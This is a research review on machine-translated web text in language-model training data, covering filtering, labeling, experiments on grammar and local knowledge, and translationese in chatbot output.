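A quality classifier might not have helped, though. A translated article about vitamins has headings, facts and complete sentences, which are roughly the features such a classifier scores highly. Most casino pages would presumably score badly, but that would be because of their content. A developer could test this by running the classifier on native articles and on machine translations of similar articles.

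Another option is to design a pipeline for a single language. For *Mangosteen* (2025), Wannaphong Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues adapted an English pipeline to Thai, with their own rules for identifying the language and filters trained on Thai text. The pipeline cut 202 million crawled documents to 25 million, and a small model's score on tests of Thai text generation rose from 3 to 11. Penedo and colleagues also found that some single-language corpora beat FineWeb2, although it did better than earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages.

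We can't tell from this how the companies with the strongest models clean their data. According to Hernández-Cano and colleagues, even developers who release their models' weights often disclose little about the training data beyond the number of tokens. Companies that keep the weights private don't publish their corpora either. They may well remove machine-translated pages, but outsiders can't check.

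### A filter that prefers machine translation

Cleaning can also increase the share of machine translation in sentence pairs collected from the web, as in CCMatrix, to train translation systems and sometimes language models. The risk arises because developers often keep only the pairs that LASER or a similar program rates as close matches.

Thompson and colleagues tested LASER on sentences that had both a professional human translation and translations from five online systems. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the machine translations scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the human ones. The gap ranged from 0.9 points for French to German to 3.9 for English to Japanese. Thompson and colleagues think LASER scores machine translations higher because it is itself based on a small translation model. Human translators also rephrase more freely, which makes a good translation look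 like a worse match.

A developer who raises the cut-off to get cleaner data will therefore tend to lose human translations first. The size of the effect on the finished corpus depends on the cut-off and on how widely the scores vary, which these averages don't show.

Thompson and colleagues suggest filtering ordinary web text as well, using machine translation detectors or the number of languages a sentence appears in. The detectors make too many mistakes on unfamiliar text to be safe on their own. Counting languages is more promising, as long as the filter keeps the original sentence.

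### How strict a filter should be

The case for strict filtering is strongest in language identification, where mislabeled text can outweigh the real text in a small language. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a classifier that scored 98% on a standard test. When its makers ran it on a web crawl and checked the results by hand, only about 5% of the text labeled as a typical language was in that language. The web has so much English that mislabeling even a tiny fraction of it can produce more text than a small language really has, and rare translations have the same problem.

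Fedorova and colleagues tried to fix such problems in the HPLT corpora. In version 3.0, half of the text labeled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin script, because the classifier covered Serbian only in Cyrillic. The label for Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, had become what they call a trash bin for noise and text in languages the classifier didn't cover. Their new classifier, OpenLID-v3, has a label for text that isn't in any language. They also tried keeping a document only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on its language. This rule produced the fewest false positives on general tests, and HPLT 4.0 uses it.

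But requiring two classifiers to agree can remove most of the correctly labeled documents. On a sample of web documents that included 110 in Latin-script Serbian, OpenLID-v3 alone recognized 55 and never applied the label wrongly, so there were no errors for a second classifier to remove. Requiring GlotLID to agree still cut the 55 to 4. On posts by Twitter users from the region, the two classifiers never agreed on Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, so no posts in those languages were kept.

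A strict filter for translated text would do even more damage in the smallest languages. FineWeb2 has 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half of the documents come from Bible sites or from Wikipedia and its sister projects, with most of these coming from the Bible sites. The Bible is a translation in all of these languages except the ancient ones it was written in. Most of these translations are careful human work, but a translationese detector could still flag them, and removing translated text would leave many languages with hardly any text.

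Human judgments of quality also may not predict how useful text is for training. In *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists rate samples from four web corpora in 11 European languages. For five of the languages, they then trained an existing model, XLM-R, further on each corpus and ranked the resulting models on four tasks.

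| Corpus | Paragraphs rated as normal running text or better | Average rank of the models (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

The models trained on CC100 did best, although the linguists had preferred two other corpora. OSCAR was the smallest corpus, which could explain its poor rank. To reduce the effect of corpus size, van Noord and colleagues also compared the models after a fifth of the training. The OSCAR models caught up with the MaCoCu and mC4 models, but the CC100 models were still the best.

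This is a useful warning against trusting a reader's impression, but it's weak evidence against filtering. XLM-R had already been trained on CC100, which may have given that corpus an advantage. It also analyzes text rather than writing it, and van Noord and colleagues acknowledge that quality may matter more for models that write. Two of the four tasks were labeling parts of speech and finding names, where the differences between corpora were mostly small. Google Translate produced some of the tests for the other two.

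The experiment also provides little evidence about machine translation, because the linguists mainly judged whether a paragraph was running text in the right language. A fluent machine translation could get the top rating.

FineWeb2's results are more relevant to chatbots because the models in that study generate text and were trained from scratch. The results support fairly strict filtering in languages with hundreds of billions of tokens to choose from, but they are not evidence about languages with only a few million. In those languages, it is safer to remove only whole sites that are clearly machine-translated.

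### Labels instead of deletion

A developer who isn't sure about a document can keep it and label it, as HPLT does. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset* (2025) describes version 2 of HPLT, which covers 193 languages and about 8 trillion tokens. A classifier has labeled documents by register, or kind of text, and the labels include "machine translation" alongside news, instructions, opinion and song lyrics. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) extends the collection to about 30 trillion tokens, adds quality estimates, and also gives the language of individual segments. In the German part, 86% of segments were identified as German, compared with 94% identified as English in the English part. The rest could include leftover English menus, but also names and short lines that the classifier got wrong.

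In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues used these labels to test which kinds of English text are good for training. The machine translation category had 306 billion tokens, almost as many as discussion forums. They trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model on up to 100 billion tokens from each category and tested each model on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The models trained on machine translation, advertising and song lyrics were the three weakest, and all three did worse than guessing on a set of hard science questions.

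This suggests that text labelled as machine translation is poor training material, but not that translation is the reason. Advertising also did badly, and a lot of machine-translated English is probably advertising. Even ordinary news did poorly. The classifier uses only the text, so it probably detects clumsy translations more easily than good ones. Training only on translated text is also an extreme case, since a real corpus mixes it with other text.

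The labels proved useful for choosing a training mixture. A model trained on instructions, descriptions and opinion pieces scored higher than models trained on all kinds of text together or on FineWeb, the English corpus. Adding forum discussions and transcribed speech made the results worse. Labeling text instead of deleting it lets everyone who uses the corpus make such choices later and change them for each model.

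A developer can also show the label to the model during training. Translation researchers have done this for years with back-translation, a way of getting more training examples. They take native text in the target language, say German, translate it into English with software, and train the system to turn the machine-made English back into the native German. In *Tagged Back-Translation* (2019), Isaac Caswell, Ciprian Chelba and David Grangier put a special token in front of each machine-made sentence. Tagging matched the best earlier method on English to German translation and beat it on English to Romanian. The earlier method added random errors to the machine-made sentences, and the researchers concluded that the errors had helped mainly by marking those sentences as artificial.

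Tianyu Gao and colleagues applied a similar idea to pretraining in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each document's source, such as "en.wikipedia.org", before its text, then left the sources out for the last part of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way performed as well as one trained the usual way on about 50% more data. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which a marker before useful biographies undid much of the harm from junk.

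Translated web pages could be labeled as translations, so that the model learns their facts without taking their style as normal German or Yiddish. A user could then request native style by starting a prompt with the label for native text. The experiments on back-translation and web sources make this plausible, but neither tested labels on translated web pages in pretraining.

Labels also make a detector's mistakes less harmful. If a detector wrongly flags an article from the Yiddish *Forward*, a filter removes it from the training data, while a labeling system only puts the wrong label in front of it, so the model still learns from the article.

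## What training on translated text does to grammar and knowledge

Models trained only on translated text do worse than models trained on native text on grammar tests and on questions about the countries where people speak the language. They can still score higher on standard tests of reading and reasoning if someone has chosen good English pages to translate. That gain probably comes mostly from the choice of pages, so we shouldn't expect it from the advice columns and casino pages that site owners translate with a plug-in.

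In most of the experiments behind these findings, one system translated all the text, and the model was trained on no native text in the language it was tested on.

### A small but consistent loss in grammar

Kunz trained English models with 125 million parameters on text that Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, using one source language per model. She trained a comparison model on native English from FineWeb. She measured grammar with BLiMP, a set of nearly identical sentence pairs such as "The boats near the pier are new" and "The boats near the pier is new". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing gives 50%.

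| Training text | Grammar, 100 MB | Grammar, 1 GB | Perplexity on Wikinews, 1 GB | Perplexity on FineWeb, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native English | 67.1% | 75.4% | 11.8 | 15.3 |
| Translated from Swedish | 67.7% | 74.4% | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Translated from Tamil | 67.5% | 73.5% | 14.1 | 25.2 |
| Translated from Estonian | 64.0% | 72.3% | 14.3 | 22.3 |
| Translated from Arabic | 65.1% | 70.9% | 13.5 | 23.5 |
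| Translated from Javanese | 65.3% | 69.0% | 15.4 | 24.7 |

With a gigabyte of text, none of the 24 models trained on translations matched the model trained on native text. Five source languages had too little text to fill the gigabyte. The models for the other 19 averaged 72.4% on grammar, three points below the native model. That gap is a bit over a third of the 8.3 points gained by training on ten times as much native text.

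With 100 megabytes, the average gap was only 1.4 points, and the models for Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi did slightly better than the native one. These models had probably learned too little grammar for the quality of the text to matter much.

On English text from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, the best models trained on translated text had 8 to 13% higher perplexity than the native model. The gap on FineWeb was much larger, at 37% for the best of them, but the native model had trained on text from that corpus, an advantage it didn't have on the other three sources.

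Some of the remaining gap may come from subject matter, because the translated pages cover whatever people write about in Telugu or Estonian. In samples of equal size, the text translated from Telugu mentioned people by name about 46,000 times and the native English text about 25,000 times. Such differences could easily affect perplexity, but they are less likely to explain mistakes in grammar.

More varied vocabulary was associated with lower perplexity at 100 megabytes, but not at a gigabyte. The link between grammar and a source language's similarity to English is less certain than the link between perplexity and translation quality. At a gigabyte, similarity in sentence structure correlated at 0.61 with the overall grammar score and at 0.74 with scores on subject-verb agreement. But when Kunz compared only the languages' rankings, the overall correlation fell to 0.32, so a few languages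 may account for much of the correlation. Tamil is a clear exception, since it is structurally distant from English but came second on grammar.

An earlier experiment found a larger drop in score on a different grammar test. Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, trained 85-million-parameter models on native English and on English translated from Hindi, then trained them further on labeled examples for each of several tests. One of these was CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English. On CoLA's scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

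| Training text | CoLA | Average of all English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Native English | 40.3 | 76.9 |
| Translated from Hindi | 31.1 | 71.8 |
| Translated, with the least predictable documents removed | 34.0 | 74.6 |
| The same, followed by 10% more training on native English | 35.8 | 75.8 |

Doshi and colleagues used a small model trained on native text to filter documents, removing those it predicted badly. Filtering and adding native text together recovered about four-fifths of the overall loss, but only half of the loss in grammar. In a version with 28 million parameters, the same steps eliminated the grammar loss. As with Kunz's smallest training sets, this kind of damage may show only in a reasonably capable model.

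The problem also appears in a larger model and another language. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages from English into nine languages. They trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the originals and the translations. It scored 67% on a French grammar test and 63% on a French vocabulary test, the lowest of the eight models compared on each. Another of the eight, mGPT, scored 74% and 71%, even though it was far worse than TransWebLLM at reasoning in French.

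The scores are all multiples of 1/119, so each test apparently has only 119 questions. TransWebLLM was five correct answers behind the next model on grammar and nine behind on vocabulary. These tests alone would be weak evidence, but they agree with the English results.

### Good pages in translation can beat average native pages

In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain from translated text. They took 155 million English documents from the part of a web corpus that quality classifiers rated highest and translated them into 36 languages. They trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of either these translations or native text from HPLT 2.0.

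Researchers compared models trained on translated text with models trained on native text, using a wide range of tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. On average, the models trained on translations needed 28 billion tokens to match the score the others reached after 100 billion, or 72% less training. After the full 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher.

Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the 15% gain, which is an average over five languages. Idahl and colleagues found about 35,000 English documents that overlapped with tests, then trained a smaller model with and without them and got nearly the same results. They trained each model only once, so small differences could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain an average gain this large.

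TransWebLLM did well on similar tests, especially in languages with little native text. It averaged 44.4% in Swahili and 38.7% in Welsh, while the best scores among the other models were 40.6% and 37.1%. Across all ten languages it averaged 45.1%, close to the 45.7% of Gemma, a model twice its size. This comparison is less controlled than the one by Idahl and colleagues, because the other models differ from TransWebLLM in much more than their training text.

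In Indian languages, models trained on translated text did slightly worse than models trained on native text. Doshi and colleagues' Hindi models averaged 77.6% on tests of understanding after training on native text and 74.3% after training on text translated from English. Filtering the translations raised the score to 76.6%, and 10% more training on native Hindi raised it to 77.5%. In Gujarati, a smaller model trained on filtered translations and extra native text scored 80.2%, slightly above the 80.0% it scored with native text alone.

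Models trained on text translated into English scored much lower when the source was Gujarati than when it was Hindi. Small English models averaged 70.9% after training on native English, 67.0% on English translated from Hindi and 59.1% on English translated from Gujarati. Doshi and colleagues suspect that the Gujarati translations were worse. Perplexity filtering raised the Gujarati score by only 1.4 points, so it can't fix every translated corpus.

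### Was it the translation or the choice of text?

The Indian and European results may differ because of how the researchers chose their English text. Doshi and colleagues took their English and native Hindi documents from a single collection, all cleaned the same way. Idahl and colleagues translated only highly rated English documents and compared the translations with native text that had been selected less strictly. They point out that better source text could account for their whole gain.

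Results from an earlier model by the group behind TransWebLLM weakly support this. *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trained CuatroLLM on educational English pages and their French, German and Spanish translations. A second model was trained on the same English pages and on filtered web text in all four languages. CuatroLLM scored 1.5 to 1.9 points higher than the second model in French, German and Spanish, but 4.1 points higher in English (54.6% against 50.5%).

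Both models were trained on the original English pages, and French translations can hardly improve a model's English itself. More likely, the translations gave CuatroLLM more training on the same educational material, while that part of the other model's training used ordinary web pages.

A cleaner experiment would translate an English corpus into another language and back, then train separate models on the original and the result. The subject matter and quality of the source pages would be the same for both models, so the comparison would isolate the effect of translation. It would exaggerate the damage somewhat, because the text would be translated twice.

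For many developers, the exact cause doesn't matter, because translation may be the only way to get enough good text. If they filtered native text in a smaller language as strictly as the English source, almost nothing might be left. Even before such filtering, HPLT 3.0 has only about 1 billion tokens of Maltese, while the translated corpus has 178 billion. But Idahl and colleagues haven't trained a Maltese model, and translation systems tend to be weaker in smaller languages, so the gain in Danish or Dutch may not carry over to them.

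### Tests that are translations themselves

Tests in languages other than English are often translated, which can favor a model trained on translated text. The questions may contain the same unnatural phrases as its training data, and they're often about the same subjects, such as American schools or household products. The table shows which models did better on several tests and where the questions came from.

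| Test | Origin of the questions | Better training text |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian common sense and school science (Idahl and colleagues) | English tests adapted by hand | Translated |
| Norwegian idioms (Idahl and colleagues) | Norwegian | Native |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quizzes (Idahl and colleagues) | Norwegian | Native |
| Whether one Hindi sentence follows from another (Doshi and colleagues) | English test translated by software | Translated, 74.8% to 73.6% |
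| Opinions in Hindi film reviews (Doshi and colleagues) | Hindi | Native, 72.6% to 69.0% |
| Answering questions about French articles (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | French | Translated, 46.9 to 34.5 |
| Summarizing French news (Wang and colleagues, 2024) | French | Native, 17.7 to 15.4 |

The Hindi results are for models trained on filtered translated text without extra native text. Translated training text gave better results on only one of the five Hindi tests of understanding, the one machine-translated from English.

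But translated tests can't fully explain CuatroLLM's results, because it was much better at answering questions about articles originally written in French. Educational text seems to help a model find and use information, even when translated. Training on ordinary French text helped more with summarizing news, where the score depends on matching the wording of a human-written summary.

Idahl and colleagues also looked for the 20 training documents closest in meaning to each test question. If their translated and native corpora covered the questions equally well, half of these documents would come from each. The translated corpus supplied 82% of them for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but only 53% for HellaSwag. The translated corpus may simply contain more science, which is a real advantage.

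Multiple-choice tests also miss differences in how well a model writes. In Swedish, models got almost the same test scores whichever of three translation systems had produced their training text, although people had rated the systems' translations very differently. When DeepSeek V3.1 judged the fluency of text that the models wrote in five languages, it preferred the models trained on better translations. It also rated all the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text.

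People disagreed with the AI judge on that last point. In blind comparisons, they chose the native model's text more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translated model's text more often only in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian. This is an early result, based on just 482 judgments, half of them in Swedish and 20 in Spanish, but it's a good reason not to rely on an AI judge to rule out a loss of fluency.

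### Idioms and local knowledge

The Norwegian tests are a fairly clean comparison because the four models differed only in their Norwegian text. Two were trained on native text from different versions of HPLT, and two on translations from different systems. Idahl and colleagues tested them at 11 points during training. At every point, both models trained on native text did better at completing idioms and at answering the broadcaster's quiz questions, which cover Norway as well as general knowledge. The results were similar in Nynorsk, the other written form of Norwegian.

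These two tests measure different kinds of loss. A system may translate the facts on an English page correctly and still use fewer Norwegian idioms than a Norwegian writer would. Quiz questions about Norway reveal a gap in the source text, because an English page about gardening or tax law rarely mentions Norwegian television or local history, and translating the page doesn't add that information.

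At the end of training, the native models also had the higher average across all 33 Norwegian test settings, which come from human-created datasets. In the other five languages, the models trained on translated text had the higher average, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of training data by choosing different tests.

TransWebLLM had a similar problem in Indonesian. Native speakers wrote COPAL-ID, a two-choice test of cause and effect in everyday Indonesian life. TransWebLLM scored 48.8%, no better than guessing, while mGPT scored 54.0%. On the standard Indonesian tests, however, TransWebLLM scored 47.5% and mGPT 39.5%. This lack of local knowledge is a separate issue from the cultural assumptions that come with translated text.

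The effect of translated text on more advanced factual knowledge is less clear. TransWebLLM averaged 25.7% on Global-MMLU, a set of school and professional exam questions in many languages, where guessing gives 25%. Because the model learned almost none of the material, its score doesn't show whether translation makes the material harder to learn.

### How far a little native text goes

Wang and colleagues continued training TransWebLLM on 90 billion tokens, about half of them from ordinary web pages. These pages made up less than 3% of all the text the model had seen, but its scores improved considerably on the tests where it had been weakest:

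| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| French grammar | 67.2% | 73.1% |
| French vocabulary | 63.0% | 76.5% |
| Everyday reasoning in Indonesian | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Standard tests, average of ten languages | 45.1% | 45.9% |

The improvement is consistent with the smaller one that Doshi and colleagues got from 10% more training on native text. Neither group trained a comparison model for the same extra time on translated text alone, so some of the gain could come from longer training. Ordinary web pages are also less formal and more varied than educational ones, which could help with vocabulary and everyday reasoning whether or not the educational pages were translations. But the standard scores barely changed, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the 13-point gain in vocabulary.

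In both experiments, the native text came at the end of training, when it may have the most influence on the model's behavior. Developers with little native text could save some of it for this stage. Training on an ordinary web crawl mixes native and translated pages throughout, and the same amount of native text might help less there.

The damage also seems to stay within the language of the translated text. Doshi and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of English and Hindi. When they replaced the native Hindi with translations but kept the native English, the models averaged 76.3 or 76.4 on English tests, compared with 75.9 for the model trained on native text in both languages. So low-quality Yiddish pages probably do little harm to a model's English, though the Hindi in this experiment was much better.

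### When both languages are in the same document

Translated text can be especially useful when the original is next to it. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied documents in two languages, such as a French thesis with an English abstract or a holiday rental listing in both languages. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). One version used normal web text, and another left out the mixed-language documents, which made up about 2% of the corpus.

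BLEU scores a model's translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with a human one. Removing the mixed documents cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only those with matching text in both languages raised it to 20.2. These were about 14% of the mixed documents, so roughly 0.3% of the corpus was responsible for most of the models' ability to translate. Documents that switched between languages without translating anything were far more common, but putting only those back raised the score to just 12.4.

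The English–German model trained without mixed documents often answered in English when it should have translated into German. It produced German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Its German translations were also worse and lost details. In one example, "his kids" became "his family".

Shao and colleagues traced this to how the models represent words. In the middle of the network, the representation closest to a word's own was that of its translation for 69% of words with normal training and 55% without mixed documents. For whole sentences, the figures were 94% and 93%. The models trained without mixed documents could still match the general meaning of sentences across languages, which may be why their scores on reasoning tests hardly changed.

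This matters for cleaning because a language classifier may give documents in two languages a low confidence score. Shao and colleagues took their text from FineWeb2 and its English counterparts, so the documents they studied had already passed the usual filters. A stricter threshold might remove such documents and leave a model much less able to translate.

Developers can also create such documents. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, trained models on English pages and their translations from the TransWebLLM corpus. They either put each translation directly after its English page or kept the two as separate documents in random order. Some models switched arrangements for the last 20 billion of their 120 billion training tokens.

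| Arrangement | French: BLEU | French: understanding | Swahili: BLEU | Swahili: understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate throughout | 19.3 | 47.7% | 9.1 | 49.4% |
| Paired throughout | 14.2 | 46.2% | 12.3 | 48.1% |
| Paired, then separate | 34.0 | 47.8% | 13.2 | 50.1% |
| Separate, then paired | 22.3 | 47.6% | 1.5 | 50.1% |

The understanding scores are averages over English and the other language. Pairing the two versions of a text first and separating them later gave the best translations in both cases. Pairing teaches a model to use the other version of a text but makes it worse at predicting text in a single language. Training on the separated texts afterward corrects this.

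The small gains in understanding are less convincing. The models that switched also got a new learning rate schedule, while the others kept their original one. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, and the new schedule ended by gradually lowering it, which often improves scores by itself. Huang and colleagues also had no model trained on native French or Swahili, so their results show how to arrange translations but not whether to use them.

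Web crawl pipelines usually sort the language versions of an article into separate parts of the corpus, which is the less useful arrangement for learning translation. Doshi and colleagues found that when Hindi text and its English originals were separate documents, including those originals improved translation no more than including other English text. So a crawl's thirty language versions of an article on winning respect at work probably teach a model little about translation.

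### What carries over to pages from a web crawl

Translated pages in web corpora probably also make a model's grammar worse, though the size of the loss may differ. The loss appeared with fairly good translations in two languages, and there's no reason to expect older plug-ins to do less damage per page. But these experiments tested models trained almost entirely on translated text in the language in question, and even the Yiddish part of mC4 seems to have more native pages than translated ones. The native text should reduce the harm, so we can't simply apply Kunz's three-point loss to such a corpus.

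The gain in reasoning mostly doesn't carry over to crawled translations, because it depended on someone selecting good English pages rather than low-effort advice articles. Some may still be useful, such as the patents in C4 or the long health articles on Slovak sites. Their value depends on both their content and the quality of the translation.

Adding translated pages to a native corpus can also weaken a model's local knowledge, but to a lesser degree. The native pages about Norwegian television are still there, but the model may see them less often if the total amount of training stays the same. A developer can compensate by training longer or repeating native documents, though that may not be enough if the translated pages contain many facts that appear only once, like the junk biographies used by Allen-Zhu and Li.

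A perplexity filter helped with both Hindi and English translated from Hindi, which suggests that removing the worst translations from a crawl is worthwhile. But the filter needs a model trained on clean native text, and it could also remove native writing in dialect or on unusual subjects.

### The experiment that would settle it

To measure the effect of accidental contamination, researchers would have to vary the share of real web translations while keeping the rest of the corpus fixed. None of the experiments above did this. Shao and colleagues came closest when they removed mixed-language documents, because this changed only a small part of a normal web corpus. Myntti and colleagues trained a model only on English web text labeled as machine translation, which would be the highest share in such an experiment.

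Slovak would be a good language for a small version of this experiment. Sites whose addresses start with "slo." contain about 370 million words of apparently machine-translated text, and there is plenty of native Slovak to mix it with. Researchers could train models the size of Kunz's on mixes with 0%, 5%, 15%, 30% and 60% translated text. They would need several runs at each level, because differences of a point or less could be due to chance.

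Each level should have two versions, one in which translated pages replace native pages, so that the total stays the same, and one in which they are added to a fixed amount of native text. If only replacement hurts the model, the problem is that translated pages displace native text, and longer training can solve it. If adding them also hurts, the translated pages are themselves harmful, and removing or labeling them is the better option.

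Two further comparisons would separate the effect of the language from the effect of the subject. One would replace the translated pages with native Slovak pages about health and lifestyle. The other would replace them with new translations of the same Russian originals by a current system, if the originals can still be found. If a model does badly even with the native pages, the problem is the subject matter. If it does badly only with the old translations, the problem is their quality.

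The tests would have to come from Slovak speakers and cover grammar, idioms and local knowledge, as well as general reasoning. For a larger version, researchers could use the English text that HPLT's classifier labeled as machine translation. Shao and colleagues used about 6,100 GPU hours for each of their 12 models, so an academic group could train a similar series at several levels of contamination.

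## Translation traces in what models write, and where they come from

When chatbots write in German or Spanish, their text often reads like a translation from English, even when they aren't asked to translate. The most likely cause is translated text in their training data, both in pretraining and in later tuning on example answers. Many models also process other languages partly through English-like representations, but researchers haven't shown that this affects the models' wording.

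### German and Spanish that look translated

Valentini and colleagues applied their classifiers, trained on speeches from the European Parliament, to text from two models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave each model the first sentence of a speech and asked it to continue in the same style for up to 2,000 tokens. A translated instruction might have made the output sound translated too, so native speakers of German and Spanish memorized the task and described it in their own words.

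The classifier labeled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. When the same models translated human speeches into German, the classifier labeled every text as translated, so the German they write directly seems to lie somewhere between native text and translation.

The classifier has only two labels, so it might label chatbot text as translated just because the text is unusual. The models' English is a good check on this. The classifier flagged some of it, but a version trained on a cleaner set of speeches, all by confirmed native speakers, flagged little or none. With the cleaner training data, the classifier still labeled the models' German as translated 18 to 26 percentage points more often than their English.

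In German, the word that best distinguished native speeches from translations was "auch" (also), which is more common in native speeches. The models used it too rarely, but they mostly avoided "äußerst" (extremely), which is typical of translations. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes such conspicuous words. Readers are much less likely to notice a slight shortage of "auch".

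Llama's Spanish may look more native to the classifier than it is. Llama uses the article "el" less than half as often as people do, and the classifier treats a low rate of "el" as a sign of native text. The classifier even flagged fewer texts as translated when Llama wrote in English and Google Translate translated the text into Spanish than when Llama wrote directly in Spanish.

Native readers generally judged less of the text to be translated than the classifier did. The German reader thought none of Gemini's sentences were translations, and the Spanish reader marked 28.6% of each model's sentences as translations. The exception was Llama's German, where the reader's figure of 37.5% almost matched the classifier's. But these percentages apparently come from only seven or eight sentences per model, and the readers were members of the research team. They also saw single sentences, while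 the classifier could count words like "auch" across about 2,000 tokens.

Both models date from the winter of 2024–25, and newer ones may write more naturally. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is in late 2026.

### Which of two Swedish sentences a model finds likelier

Sentence pairs, which BLiMP uses to test grammar, can also show whether a model assigns a higher probability to translated phrasing than to idiomatic phrasing. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) contains 600 such pairs, made from subtitle lines. Each has a translation by OPUS, a neural system from before the era of language models, and a more idiomatic version by a native speaker. For "Let's go", the literal version is "Låt oss gå" and the idiomatic one is "Nu går vi" (now we go).

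The 16 models tested had at most 12 billion parameters. Given only the Swedish sentences, they favored the human version in 46 to 58% of pairs, where chance is 50%. That's a poor result, because the researchers had deliberately chosen sentences where the OPUS version sounded translated.

The models did even worse when the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation, favoring the human version in only 32 to 49% of pairs. Adding earlier lines of dialogue helped, but not enough to offset the effect of the English sentence. So models probably show more translation traces in tests where they translate than in tests where they write freely.

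Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, ran a similar test with sentence pairs from a book about translated-sounding Swedish. Some of the idiomatic versions were much shorter, which could distort the comparison, so she also used a subset of pairs of equal length in which one sentence was clearly better. A Swedish version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters favored the idiomatic sentence in 82% of these 134 pairs. It still made mistakes a Swede would notice. For "I enjoy drawing", it favored "Jag njuter av att rita", which copies the English verb, over the natural "Jag tycker om att rita".

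Llama 3 needed more training to learn to avoid translated phrasing than to learn any other skill in the study. On most of the grammar tests, it was already close to its final score before it was trained on any extra Scandinavian text.

### Three explanations and what they predict

- Imitation of pretraining text: the model reproduces the translated phrasing in its corpus. Traces should be present before any tuning, increase with the share of translated text, and decrease with more native text.
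- English-leaning processing: the model works out what to say in a form close to English and then puts it into the other language. Traces should appear even if all the training text in that language is native, and they should be stronger in models that rely more on English.
- Tuning on translated examples: the model learns the phrasing from translated instructions and answers after pretraining. Traces should increase sharply during tuning, and better examples should reduce them.

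All three can be true of the same model. The last is also a form of imitation, but it's worth separating from the first because a developer can replace a few hundred thousand tuning examples much more easily than a pretraining corpus.

### Evidence for imitation

A model can pick up translation traces from its training text alone. Each of Kunz's small English models was trained only on English translated from a single source language, with no later tuning, so neither of the other explanations applies. Each model also predicted text better when it had been translated from a language similar to the model's own source language, so the models had learned traces of particular languages rather than just worse English.

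It's less clear how much this matters in a chatbot, where translated text is only part of the corpus. In tests by Kunz and colleagues, extra training on Scandinavian text raised Llama 3's share of idiomatic choices from 57% to 81% on the pairs from the book, and from 48% to 57% on the subtitles. This is what we would expect if the model imitates its training text and most of the added text was native. But the added text isn't public, and more training on Swedish should improve the results anyway.

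### English in the middle of the network

A language model processes text in layers, and only the last layer is meant to produce a word. A method called the logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the English "flower" was more probable than the Chinese word in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The English word also came first when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, which requires no translation.

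Wendler and colleagues think the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these representations lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model writes an English answer and translates it.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended this to whole sentences and four other models. In a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun first appeared in English, while "du" and "le" did not. The share of words that passed through English varied by model. In Mandarin, it was 41% for Aya, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71% for Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English. Some of the matches may be false in languages that share words with English, such as Dutch, where "water" is the same word.

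They also made the models write about a chosen topic by changing the models' internal representations. Changes calculated from English sentences worked better than those calculated from sentences in the output language. English-like representations therefore influence what a model writes about, but the experiment didn't test whether they make its phrasing less natural.

One reason to doubt this is that the words that pass through English are mostly nouns and verbs, while the strongest clue in German was the function word "auch". This isn't decisive, because a sentence planned around English nouns and verbs might end up without "auch".

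Kunz ran a better test by training two models with 135 million parameters on the same Swedish web text, one from scratch and the other starting from a model already trained on English. The model with English training favored the idiomatic sentence in 69% of pairs, compared with 58% for the model trained only on Swedish. It should have done worse if a background in English caused translated phrasing. The English training may have made it a better model overall, which could hide some harm, but the result makes it unlikely that English in pretraining is the main problem.

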